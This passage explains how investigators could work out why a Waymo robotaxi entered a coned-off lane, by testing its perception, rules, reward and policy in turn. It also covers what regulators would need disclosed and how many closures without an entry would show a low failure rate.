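1. Give the planner the correct information about the closure. If the car now stays out, recognition or the map contributed to the entry.
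2. If it still enters, remove the rules that might have excluded the open lane.
3. If it enters even then, score both drives with the reward. If entering scores higher, the reward is wrong. If staying out scores higher, the likelier fault is in the policy or the list of candidates.

The first step can miss a fault when two are present, because correcting the information can keep the car out even though the penalty is also too low. Investigators should therefore compare the scores whatever the first two steps show.

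If the car carries only a trained policy, it may not compute any scores on the road, so the company would have to score the two drives with the reward it used in training. Waymo, for example, might check whether the Critic rates the entry as bad driving when given correct information about the cones. A good rating would suggest a flaw in the objective, while a bad one would suggest that the Driver had not learned to avoid closures, perhaps because the Simulator contained too few of them.

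Blaming a *recovered* reward also requires the company to disclose how it fitted the reward, including the recordings, the features, the behavioural model, and any later adjustments by hand. An engineer may have had to choose the penalty for entering a coned-off lane, as with the penalty for crashes.

The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in the June, school-bus and flood filings, although it explained the mechanism elsewhere in the school-bus filing. A company may have good commercial reasons not to publish its planner's scores, but it could show them to a regulator in confidence.

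Outsiders also need to know how often the cars handle lane closures correctly. Seven entries in 70 closures would be a 10% failure rate, while seven in 70,000 would be 0.01%. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the state's restrictions will remain until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. If the regulator wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 closures without an entry, by the rule of three. Those closures would have to be spread over enough different sites that one easy layout doesn't account for most of them.
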